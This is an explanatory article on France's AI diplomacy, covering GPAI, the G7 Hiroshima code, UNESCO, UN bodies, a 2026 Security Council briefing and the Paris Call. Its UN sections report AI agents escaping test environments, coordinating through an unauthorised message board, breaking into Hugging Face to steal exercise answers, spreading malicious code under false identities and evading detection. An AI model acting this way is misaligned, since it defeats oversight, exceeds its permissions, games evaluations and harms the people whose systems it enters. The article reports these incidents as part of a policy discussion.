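# France's diplomacy on artificial intelligence: the Global Partnership on AI, the G7, the UN and the Global South

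## What did France and Canada create with the Global Partnership on AI, and what became of it?

Since 2018, France has tried to shape how countries cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI). Its first initiative, with Canada, was an international body of experts that became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). It has since also worked through the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), UNESCO and the United Nations. In September 2026, it raised the risks of the most capable models at the UN Security Council.

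These forums differ in their membership and in whether their decisions are binding. The G7 consists of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. G7 communiqués are not binding. The OECD, based in Paris, has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy, and its recommendations on AI carry political weight but no legal force. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, is also based in Paris. Almost every state is a member, and its recommendation on AI is voluntary too. The UN Security Council has fifteen members, five of which, including France, are permanent and have a veto. It can pass resolutions that bind every UN member.

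In France, the president announces the initiatives and the minister for digital affairs does much of the negotiating. Cédric O filled that role for GPAI, with the foreign ministry's support, according to an account of the launch in Russian Mind. The foreign ministry also has an Ambassador for Digital Affairs. David Martinon held that post when he moderated a panel at a UN internet conference in Paris, according to Digital Watch's *IGF 2018 high-level panel discussion* (2018). Inria, the national research institute for digital science, runs France's part of GPAI.

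### A climate panel for AI

Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, and President Emmanuel Macron announced the idea on 7 June 2018, just before a G7 summit in Canada. The *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called for an "international study group" of government experts, scientists, companies and civil society. The group had to be able to work independently, with the support of a small permanent structure. It would analyse the scientific, technical and socioeconomic information that governments need to understand AI and its consequences. A task force would settle the design by the end of the year.

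Macron soon described the plan in more ambitious terms. In the *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron* (2018), delivered at UNESCO on 12 November, he promised to use France's 2019 G7 presidency to create an equivalent of the "renowned IPCC" for AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) recruits scientists to assess published research rather than doing its own. It issues large reports every several years, and governments approve the summaries line by line, which makes it hard for them to dispute the findings later. Macron wanted the AI version to have the OECD's full support on innovation and UNESCO's on ethics.

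The comparison with the climate panel came from the leaders behind GPAI, and it also shaped GPAI's language. In a question-and-answer document, GPAI described its task as assessing information on a "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis" and mentioned "options for adaptation and mitigation". Both phrases come almost unchanged from the IPCC's statement of its role.

By December 2018, the design of the proposed International Panel on AI (IPAI) had begun to diverge from that of the IPCC. Under the mandate that the Prime Minister of Canada released that month, the panel would write reports and assessments "at the request of its members", whereas the IPCC surveys its whole field on a regular cycle. The panel would also track other AI initiatives, look for gaps between them and help countries coordinate. Its mission was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", which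 assumes that adoption is desirable and so differs from a neutral assessment of evidence.

In October 2019, Malik Ghallab, a French AI researcher who was co-organising a preparatory conference in Paris, told CNRS Le Journal, in *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable*, that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had inspired the project but that the new body would probably work differently. He described a council of governments, a steering committee of states and experts, a permanent secretariat, working groups and a yearly plenary, but nothing like the IPCC's assessment reports. A *Nature* editorial, *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019), urged governments to support the group and protect it from undue influence.

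### Why the United States refused, and why it joined

In May 2019, Cédric O and his Canadian counterpart, Navdeep Bains, published a draft declaration with ten shared values and said the panel would formally start at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August. Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The United States was the only other G7 country not on that list.

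Washington did support some international texts on AI. In the same month, it was among 42 countries that approved the OECD AI Principles. Alexander (2019) announced the approval for the US government in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*. The OECD calls them the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and democratic values, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The text also makes five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding, skills and international cooperation. A month later, the G20, which includes China, drew on the OECD principles for its own AI principles.

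The Trump administration said it had refused to join the French-Canadian body partly because it feared a conflict with the OECD's framework, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020). The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) reports that White House officials also thought the group would hurt American technology firms, although it could neither regulate companies nor issue binding recommendations.

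The effect was visible in the G7's *Stratégie de Biarritz pour une transformation numérique ouverte, libre et sûre* (2019), in which the leaders "take note" of a Global Partnership on AI, "as well as other initiatives on the subject". In diplomatic drafting, that phrase acknowledges something without endorsing it. In the next sentence, by contrast, they welcome the OECD's support for their work on AI. The strategy dropped both the word "Panel" and the launch.

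The United States changed its mind about joining the partnership in May 2020 because of China. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but that this one mattered as a check on Beijing's use of AI for surveillance. *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), an opinion article reposted by the White House, presents the partnership as a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. Cédric O had already been warning the Americans that their absence would help China.

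Washington joined a different plan from the one it had refused. The draft of May 2019 had its own list of values, whereas the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) commits members to human rights and democratic values "as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI". The OECD also hosts the secretariat. These changes met the American complaint about overlap almost point by point, but the Americans cannot be credited with all of them, because Macron had announced the OECD secretariat in October 2019, seven months before they joined. UNESCO, which Macron had wanted as a second pillar, took part in the project but got no comparable role. The purpose had also narrowed. GPAI would "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied projects, rather than become the world's reference on what AI is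 doing.

### How GPAI worked

GPAI started on 15 June 2020 with 15 founding members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. China was not among them. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) required later applicants to show a commitment to the values in the OECD text, and China seems unlikely to meet that requirement or to want to apply.

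A council of government representatives took all major decisions, including those on membership, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. Below it, a steering committee of five governments and six people from outside government drew up work plans and set up working groups. The five governments in its first year were Canada, France, Italy, Japan and the United States. The secretariat at the OECD in Paris served both bodies.

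The experts sat in four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Two centres of expertise did the groups' administrative and research work. The Montreal centre supported the first two groups, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chaired the one on responsible AI. The Paris centre, at Inria, supported the other two, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*.

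BetaKit's *Canada, France officially launch global initiative to advance responsible use of AI* reported that Canada and Quebec promised up to 15 million Canadian dollars over five years for their side. The launch announcement contains no figure for Paris. Each host country pays for its own centre, so a good part of GPAI's working capacity has depended on the budgets of a few governments.

One result of this arrangement is a project that the Future of Work group began in 2021 to involve students in its study of AI and jobs. According to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*, the project has since spread to three continents, and each centre runs its own branch: Montreal has a programme named SimuvAction, Inria holds a student competition called the AI Grand Challenge, and students from Tokyo do field research. Participants present their findings in online discussions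 and at GPAI events, and together they produce blogs, reports, policy briefs and technical tools. After five years, the project is a lively exchange programme for students, but the OECD mentions no government that has acted on any of the policy briefs.

At the first GPAI summit, which Canada held online in December 2020, Macron (2020) said in *Remarks by President Emmanuel Macron* that France would take over the presidency of the council and host the 2021 plenary and summit. The second summit met in Paris that November. He defended the partnership by arguing that work on biased algorithms and the misuse of data helps to prevent discrimination, mass surveillance and disinformation, and he no longer spoke of a climate panel.

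### Reports without readers?

Critics usually complain that GPAI's experts produced reports and governments carried on as before. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who heads the technology centre at the French think tank Ifri, calls GPAI's progress "modest" in *Promesses artificielles ou régulation réelle* (2025). She lists the regular criticisms: too few members, too few of them from the Global South (seven, by her count, in a body of 28 countries and the EU), no binding agreements and little effect. *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), from the American think tank Brookings, attributes more of the problem to GPAI's design, arguing that it never had a suitable structure, a stable budget or a clear mission that outsiders could understand.

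GPAI's defenders reply that changing policy directly was never its main purpose. The centres present their work as practical, testing ideas on real cases and handing over tools. This claim has some merit. One project pairs teams building responsible AI systems with experienced mentors, and opened applications for a third international cohort in 2025. Another turns research on sharing government data into workshops for member states. GPAI also took part as a guest in the Hiroshima process, the G7's work on advanced AI that began in 2023.

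But these are mostly records of activity, such as people attending and teams applying. They do not include a law, regulation or purchasing rule that a government changed because of GPAI. The OECD Principles are no more binding than anything GPAI wrote, yet De Roucy-Rochegonde counts 47 adhering countries and notes that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN have all used the OECD's definition of an AI system in their rules or policy guidance. GPAI's lack of legal force therefore cannot by itself explain its weak record. Legislators could copy the OECD's short text, but it is much less obvious what a ministry should do with GPAI's many separate projects.

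### The merger with the OECD

In 2024 the members decided to stop running GPAI as a separate body. According to the proposal for the change (GPAI, 2024), the secretariat drafted it at their request after meetings in March and June, and the members' executive approved it on 4 June on the condition that the role of the expert centres be made clearer. This is not surprising, since the centres were the part of GPAI that had no natural place inside the OECD and in which France and Canada had invested most. India, which held the chair, announced the merger with the OECD at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July.

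Every OECD country now belongs, whether or not it had applied to GPAI. Together with Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore, that made 44 countries, and Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. *What is GPAI*, from NICT, the Japanese research institute that hosts a third centre in Tokyo, gives the total as "46 countries and regions" as of April 2026, but its list has 47 names: 46 countries, still including the United States, and the European Union.

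The larger membership has done little to address the complaint about representation. Nine or ten of the 46 countries, or about a fifth, belong to the Global South, depending on whether Singapore is counted. De Roucy-Rochegonde's earlier figure was a quarter. Four of these countries (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico) are included as OECD members. Senegal is the only African member.

Brookings expected the merger to rescue GPAI because it would give members more say, a more dependable budget and better links to other AI bodies. This seems right on money and administration. GPAI had struggled to fund itself and now has a permanent organisation behind it. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* explains that GPAI's council still brings ministers together with business, trade unions and civil society.

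The OECD has largely absorbed the French-Canadian project. It provides the secretariat, the guiding principles and most of the members. The expert centres, which once supported the core of GPAI's work, now run "GPAI Associated Projects" that complement the main mission, nine of them in the 2026 work plan. The centres keep a voice on the council and, according to CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, have begun to present themselves as the Network of Centres for International Cooperation in AI. The American objection of 2019, that the new body would duplicate the OECD, has in effect prevailed. Macron had originally wanted a standing scientific assessment of AI modelled on the climate panel. GPAI never carried this out, and the UN eventually set up an expert panel for the purpose.

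## What has France done through the G7, the OECD and UNESCO?

In 2023, a year before GPAI ceased to be a separate body, the G7 began its own work on the most advanced AI systems, on the initiative of Japan, which held the presidency. The leaders met in Hiroshima that May, about six months after ChatGPT's public release, and told their ministers to discuss generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The digital ministers issued a first statement on 7 September, according to G7 Research Group's *G7/8 Digital Ministers Meetings*. On 30 October the leaders published eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers.

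### The Hiroshima code

The code has the same eleven points as the principles, with more detail on each. Developers should test a system before and after release for serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and fix what they find. They should publish what the system can do and where it fails, share information about incidents, protect the model from theft and, where technically feasible, mark AI-generated content. The code also covers personal data and intellectual property, research on safety, technical standards, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and disease. No authority checks compliance, and there is no penalty for non-compliance.

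France approved these texts as a G7 member, but official credit went to other countries. The G7 ministers' declaration of 29 May 2026, adopted under France's chairmanship, named Japan as the founder of the process and Italy and Canada as the presidencies that advanced its reporting framework. France's clearest use of the code was in an argument within the European Union.

### Codes of conduct or law?

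In November 2023, during the last weeks of negotiations on the EU's AI Act, the European Parliament wanted binding duties for the companies that build general-purpose models, the large models on which others base their products. France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper, arguing that the risks lie in how people use AI rather than in the technology, and that the EU should not impose untested rules on the models themselves. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow the G7's Hiroshima principles. Developers would have to publish a description of each model's capabilities and limits. The EU would impose no sanctions at first, but could add them later if companies kept breaking the code.

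This was consistent with France's support for the G7 code, which the three governments had endorsed weeks earlier. But critics said France was simply protecting Mistral AI, a French developer founded that spring, and Germany was protecting its own developer, Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, who had negotiated GPAI as digital minister, was by then an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, and he campaigned against the stricter rules. Thierry Breton, the French EU commissioner in charge of the Act, said publicly that Mistral was defending its business and not the general interest. Others objected that if the law covered only uses, small firms building on a model would be responsible for flaws that only its developer could find or repair.

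The critics' explanation seems to have considerable merit. When France chaired the EU Council in spring 2022, it proposed applying some of the Act's requirements to general-purpose systems. ChatGPT and Mistral both arrived between that proposal and the November 2023 paper, so France may also have changed its mind because the technology suddenly looked more valuable. The two motives are hard to separate because much of the technology's value to France came from having a national champion.

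The three governments got part of what they wanted. The compromise of December 2023 required documentation for all general-purpose models, with lighter requirements for many open models, and added testing and incident reporting for the most powerful. It kept a code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the law. France accepted the deal in February 2024 after holding out for concessions.

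### What the reporting record shows

The case for voluntary codes depends on whether they change how companies behave. The G7's only systematic evidence comes from the reporting framework that the OECD launched in February 2025, a questionnaire open to any organisation that develops advanced AI. Its seven sections cover risk identification, risk management and security, public disclosure, governance and incident handling, the marking of AI-generated content, the safety research the organisation funds, and the benefits of its work to society. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

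Nineteen organisations answered the first round in April 2025, and 31 had answered the revised version by 2 October 2026, according to Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) in the Japanese news article *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. Seven were Japanese companies both times. The G7 ministers had already welcomed "significantly broader private sector engagement" in May 2026, before the second set of answers came out. Even 31 is a small number for a framework intended for worldwide use. The process also has a Friends Group of governments that support its aims, which has grown to 69 countries and the EU. Joining it does not oblige a country's companies to report.

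The framework makes companies' practices easier to compare, and customers and regulators can hold a company to the safeguards it has described in public. But there is little sign so far that the code has changed how anyone builds or releases a model. Companies choose whether to answer, so those with the fewest safeguards to report can decline, and the disclosure seems to have come mostly from companies already inclined to disclose. The largest developers among the early participants were also writing safety policies for their own reasons. Anthropic, for example, published its first in September 2023, a month before the code appeared. Marking content is one of the code's eleven points, but the OECD's analysis of the first round found that watermarks and similar tools were still rare outside some large firms.

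### France in the chair

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and began with a meeting of digital ministers in Paris on 29 May, hosted by Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs. Their declaration covers secure AI, AI adoption by small firms, energy and resources, and the protection of minors online. On security, the ministers acknowledged design flaws, cyber vulnerabilities and misuse for chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to all of them. They did not mention the risk of people losing control of an AI system.

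The ministers also agreed on a shared vocabulary for describing degrees of "AI openness". This has some commercial importance because companies often call a model open source when they have released only its trained parameters. France had an interest in the matter, as Mistral built its reputation on such open-weight models.

American reservations made the declaration's text on the sustainability of data centres less ambitious, according to Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*. The text still supports reliable energy supply and the "voluntary sharing of knowledge and best practices".

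The declaration also distinguishes French projects from collective ones, since the ministers labelled several as the presidency's own. They were noticeably cooler about these. A G7 cybersecurity group published a separate text on AI components in mid-May. This text came from Germany and Italy during Canada's presidency, and it lists the minimum information organisations need about the parts of an AI system to find weaknesses quickly.

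| Text or project | Who proposed or negotiated it | Response of the G7 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Japan began the process; Italy and Canada advanced the framework | Ministers commended the revised version |
| Minimum list of AI components | Germany and Italy | The cyber group published it |
| "Meta-detector", which combines several tools for spotting AI-generated content | France | Ministers said that expert talks might help to improve it |
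| Overview of ways to save resources in the digital sector | France | Ministers took note |
| Policy paper on AI agents, led by Inria | France | Ministers took note |
| Scientific platform on online risks to minors | France | Members will discuss its launch |

### The lunch at Evian

Three days before the leaders' summit of 15 to 17 June, the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to deny all non-Americans access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then suspended them for every customer, as ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reported. Mythos can find flaws in software, which makes it useful for both defending and attacking computer systems. The episode gave the Europeans a stronger argument than any in the declaration, because America's closest allies had suddenly lost access to the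 model without having a say.

On the last day of the Evian summit, Macron hosted a working lunch for the leaders and about a dozen technology executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic took part. The guest list also included the heads of Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from the United Kingdom, so every G7 country had a company on it. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reads the list as a sign that none of the other G7 countries wanted to depend on the United States. The leaders of Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the discussion on digital technology and AI as guests.

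The leaders adopted nine joint statements at the summit, none of them about AI as such. Their agreed position on frontier models is a single paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). In it, they ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks, especially for the financial sector, with supervisors and technology companies. They also ask the G7's cyber expert group, made up of specialists from financial authorities, to share more information "as appropriate". The United States accepted this paragraph, which seems to contain nothing it would have objected to. Bitter says the leaders also agreed on impartial evaluations and common methods for assessing AI models, but that wording is not in the growth statement, and he does not name the text it comes from. The United States also supported a separate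 call on protecting minors online.

More consequentially, the leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use advanced American models despite the restrictions, chiefly to strengthen their cyber defences. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued at the lunch that European access to the best models was in both sides' interest, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). She also praised American steps to make companies release powerful models responsibly. The growth statement does not mention the scheme. The United States had agreed to discuss access but kept the decision for itself. Li (2026), in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*, saw the same imbalance in the wider debate, with American strategic interests increasingly shaping the global rules that AI companies say they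 want.

Macron (2026) gave a more ambitious account at his closing press conference, saying that the leaders had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share information about security. Ministers would finalise it in September. He presented the platform as the next step after GPAI and said that the need for regulation was now clear. This differs considerably from France's position in 2023, although he did not say whether the standards would be binding.

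### After the summit

Canada had the most concrete plan for such a body. On 22 September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The proposal was based on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators around the world.

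The digital ministers met again, online and under French chairmanship, on 20 October. According to Akinai, they discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before release, and the need for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. This time the text did refer to unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. But it was a chair's statement, issued in the presidency's own name, and it commits the other members to less than a joint declaration would. The only new body it suggested was a possible high-level group to connect four existing G7 channels, which separately cover digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, and the ministers did not decide to create it. When France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, Canada was the only other G7 country among the first signatories, as the Prime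 Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) shows.

In early December the presidency also hosted a summit of competition authorities on the main inputs to AI, such as computing power, data, energy and talent. The Autorité de la concurrence announced the event in *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

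As Bitter points out, the G7 also excludes China, which undermines any claim to speak for the world. No presidency could easily fix this weakness. Macron did include China in a video conference on 11 June, but it was about trade and economic imbalances. Guest countries were welcome at the AI lunch in June. In October, the five invited governments could join only the discussion on minors, and the G7 members, the EU and the OECD discussed frontier models among themselves.

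### UNESCO

UNESCO has a much broader membership than the G7. In November 2021 its 193 member states, including China and Russia, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. It starts from human rights and dignity, the environment, diversity and peaceful societies, and turns these into ten principles and advice on eleven policy areas, from data and education to health and gender. Some of it is more specific than anything in the G7 code. Under the Recommendation, for example, governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and should not give AI systems legal personality. Members are supposed to report periodically on their actions, but face no penalty for ignoring the text.

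To help governments apply it, UNESCO developed a readiness assessment. A national team answers questions about the country's laws, society, economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure, and the resulting report recommends reforms. Dozens of countries, many in the Global South, have begun or completed an assessment. Chile, one of the first to finish, updated its national AI policy and sent an AI bill to its congress in 2024, and UNESCO presents both as following from its recommendations. This is better evidence of influence than the Hiroshima reports provide, but Chile was already working on AI policy, and a government that volunteers for an assessment probably intends to act anyway.

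Audrey Azoulay, a former French culture minister, was UNESCO's director-general from 2017 to 2025, when Khaled El-Enany, an Egyptian, succeeded her. She made AI ethics a priority, appointed the 24 experts who wrote the first draft and promoted the result around the world. Her work should not be counted as French diplomacy, because a director-general may not take instructions from any government, the member states negotiated the final text, and Gabriela Ramos, a Mexican official, ran the department responsible. France supported the project, as Macron had promised in 2018, but so did nearly every other member state.

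Hosting UNESCO's headquarters gives France easy access to officials and delegations, and a venue for speeches such as the one in which Macron called for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It gives France no additional vote and no control over the agenda or the staff. The same is true of hosting the OECD, where France's main advantage was having co-founded the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD later absorbed.

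The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO again, with effect from the end of December 2026. It pays about 8% of the budget, so funding for the readiness assessments may be harder to secure. The withdrawal matters less for the Recommendation itself, because the United States was also outside UNESCO from the end of 2018 until 2023 and was not among the states that adopted the text. France's position as host could not bring the country with the most powerful AI companies into UNESCO's main agreement on AI.

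## What does France want from the UN, and what did it obtain in 2026?

France has used the UN for the part of its AI diplomacy that needs both the United States and China, because both are members. China is outside the G7, and the United States is leaving UNESCO. France has supported two new bodies under the General Assembly, where every state has one vote, and in September 2026 it used its permanent seat to bring AI before the Security Council.

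### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024, UN members promised to create an expert panel and a regular governmental meeting on AI. The promise was part of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital cooperation. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the details, and the General Assembly adopted the result without a vote in August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They assess existing research and write a yearly summary that should inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings all member states together with companies, researchers and civil society to discuss AI rules. The resolution scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and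 neither can make rules.

France supported both bodies. The declaration of the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025, committed the signatories to starting them and to avoiding duplication with existing efforts. China and India signed the declaration, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. France also joined the consensus of August 2025. Its specific contribution to the negotiations is harder to identify, partly because EU countries usually coordinate their positions in the General Assembly. The Assembly approved the Panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and America's European allies voted in favour.

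The Panel is closer to the "IPCC for AI" that Macron proposed in 2018 than GPAI ever was. The main difference from the IPCC is that governments do not have to approve the Panel's findings, which makes them easier to ignore but lets the experts work much faster. As the General Assembly opened in September 2026, the Panel described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation at New York University reports this in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

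### From misuse to loss of control

The Security Council had discussed AI several times since 2023, mostly as a tool that people might misuse. At its open debate in September 2025, speakers called AI a "double-edged sword" and warned about its weaponisation, especially by armed forces, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. France took a similar line on 31 December, when it joined Denmark and Greece in supporting a statement initiated by Slovenia. The Council's other eleven members did not sign it. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* says the statement recognised both AI's potential for peace and security and the significant risks of irresponsible use.

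Nine months later, France was worried about models that act against their developers' intentions. Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister, explained the change in an article in *Le Grand Continent*, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He wrote that between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI's models got around protections meant to keep them off the internet and entered Hugging Face to steal the answers to an exercise they had been set. Several versions of Anthropic's Claude, which were not supposed to have internet access either, entered a company's systems without permission and tried to spread malicious code under false identities. Barrot stressed that both companies had already promised to make their models more secure, and thought it naive to assume that governments knew about every incident.

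The first case also concerned France directly, because Hugging Face is a Franco-American company. On the day the Council met, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

France could act quickly because it held the Council's presidency, which rotates monthly. The president has wide discretion over what the Council discusses, and no member can veto a decision on the agenda. Barrot called a ministerial briefing for 23 September, the day after Macron's speech to the General Assembly, and invited the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

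### Is AI a matter for the Security Council?

The UN Charter makes the Security Council responsible for international peace and security, so France had to show that AI affects them. It argued that AI makes dual-use expertise, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. This argument has a good precedent in Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004 and which obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state actors. If AI makes such weapons easier to build, it adds to the problem the resolution addresses.

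The argument about loss of control is newer, because AI could cause harm without any state or armed group intending it. But the Security Council has addressed unintended threats before, most clearly in 2014, when it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. France's legal case seems reasonably strong, but its difficulty was political, since the United States could veto any resolution.

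Barrot, who chaired the meeting, said that AI development must keep pace with people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks. He urged states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen safeguards and oversight, and set up a global mechanism for governing AI (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua).

### What the invited speakers proposed

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had co-chaired a GPAI working group, spoke as co-chair of the UN Scientific Panel. He said that some companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he named catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats, and wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared reporting system and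 international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for licensing, which requires a company to get permission for an activity in advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. He wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and experts could share information about vulnerabilities. He added that the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone".

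Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could be a risk to all of humanity if managed poorly. He proposed that states could start with narrow agreements that rival powers might accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He said they would also need ways to verify what models can do, and common standards for testing them for misuse and loss of control (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, Associated Press, 2026).

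Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said his company had been attacked by AI and had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools had more restrictions (Chronicle.lu, *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful*, 2026). His account complicates the case for tighter safeguards, because restrictions that hinder attackers can also hinder victims. It also gives other countries a practical reason to want a choice of suppliers.

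### How the other powers replied

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who had helped bring the United States into GPAI in 2020, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or constrain it with a "new global governance structure". He warned that international dialogue must not drift in that direction. He had told the Council much the same a year earlier, so the summer's incidents had apparently not changed the American position. But he offered allies and partners a share in the benefits of American technology.

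China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. The Center on International Cooperation describes the American and Chinese replies as coming from opposite positions. China generally favours a large role for the UN, and in 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. On whether global institutions should govern AI, France was therefore closer to China than to its ally, the United States. But Fu spoke in general terms and did not commit China to any of the specific measures that the four guests had proposed.

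Russia's deputy representative agreed that people must keep control of AI, but said that each state should set its own controls. Any international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to Shang and Tan. A consensus rule would let Russia block an agreement, and an intergovernmental dialogue would give company executives a minor role at most.

France's clearest support came from the United Kingdom. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said that the executives were telling governments "in stark terms" that companies could not be left to prevent a disaster, and he agreed with them. He wanted a single set of global standards and promised to put the control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

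The Council does not appear to have adopted any text. The meeting was a briefing, at which members hear speakers and make statements, and press accounts mention no resolution or presidential statement. A presidential statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members, which was very unlikely after Kratsios's speech. Barrot later called the meeting the first step of a regulatory effort that would take time but was "irreversible". The effort seems more certain to be slow than to be irreversible, because the Council has no obligation to return to the subject once another country sets the agenda.

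France did obtain a public record of the heads of two leading AI companies telling the Council that they needed governments to set limits. This makes it harder for either company to oppose all such limits later. However, the most concrete agreement on AI incidents that month was a channel that the United States and China arranged without France or the UN.

### The Paris Call

Seven weeks after the Council meeting, Macron convened a smaller group of about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. They met on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, and produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a non-binding declaration signed by governments and companies.

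#### Who signed

The published counts of signatories differ because governments kept joining. The Prime Minister of Canada listed six states on 9 November (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and said the text was still open to signature. The next day, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine is the better figure because the Dutch list is more recent.

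It also has nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also included Sakana AI of Japan, which the Dutch list omits without explanation. Canada named four supporters from civil society as well, including Bengio's safety organisation LawZero and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of Ifri, who had criticised GPAI's modest results.

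The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Germany and Italy are also not among the signatories, although a German company and an Italian company are.

The signatories are quite different from those of the AI Action Summit declaration in 2025. China signed that declaration, but Britain refused, complaining that it was too vague on global governance and avoided hard questions of national security. The Paris Call is almost entirely about those questions, which probably helps explain why Britain signed this time. Britain brings considerable expertise in testing models, but France lost China, the only country besides the United States that builds many of the most capable ones.

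#### Common evaluation and risk management

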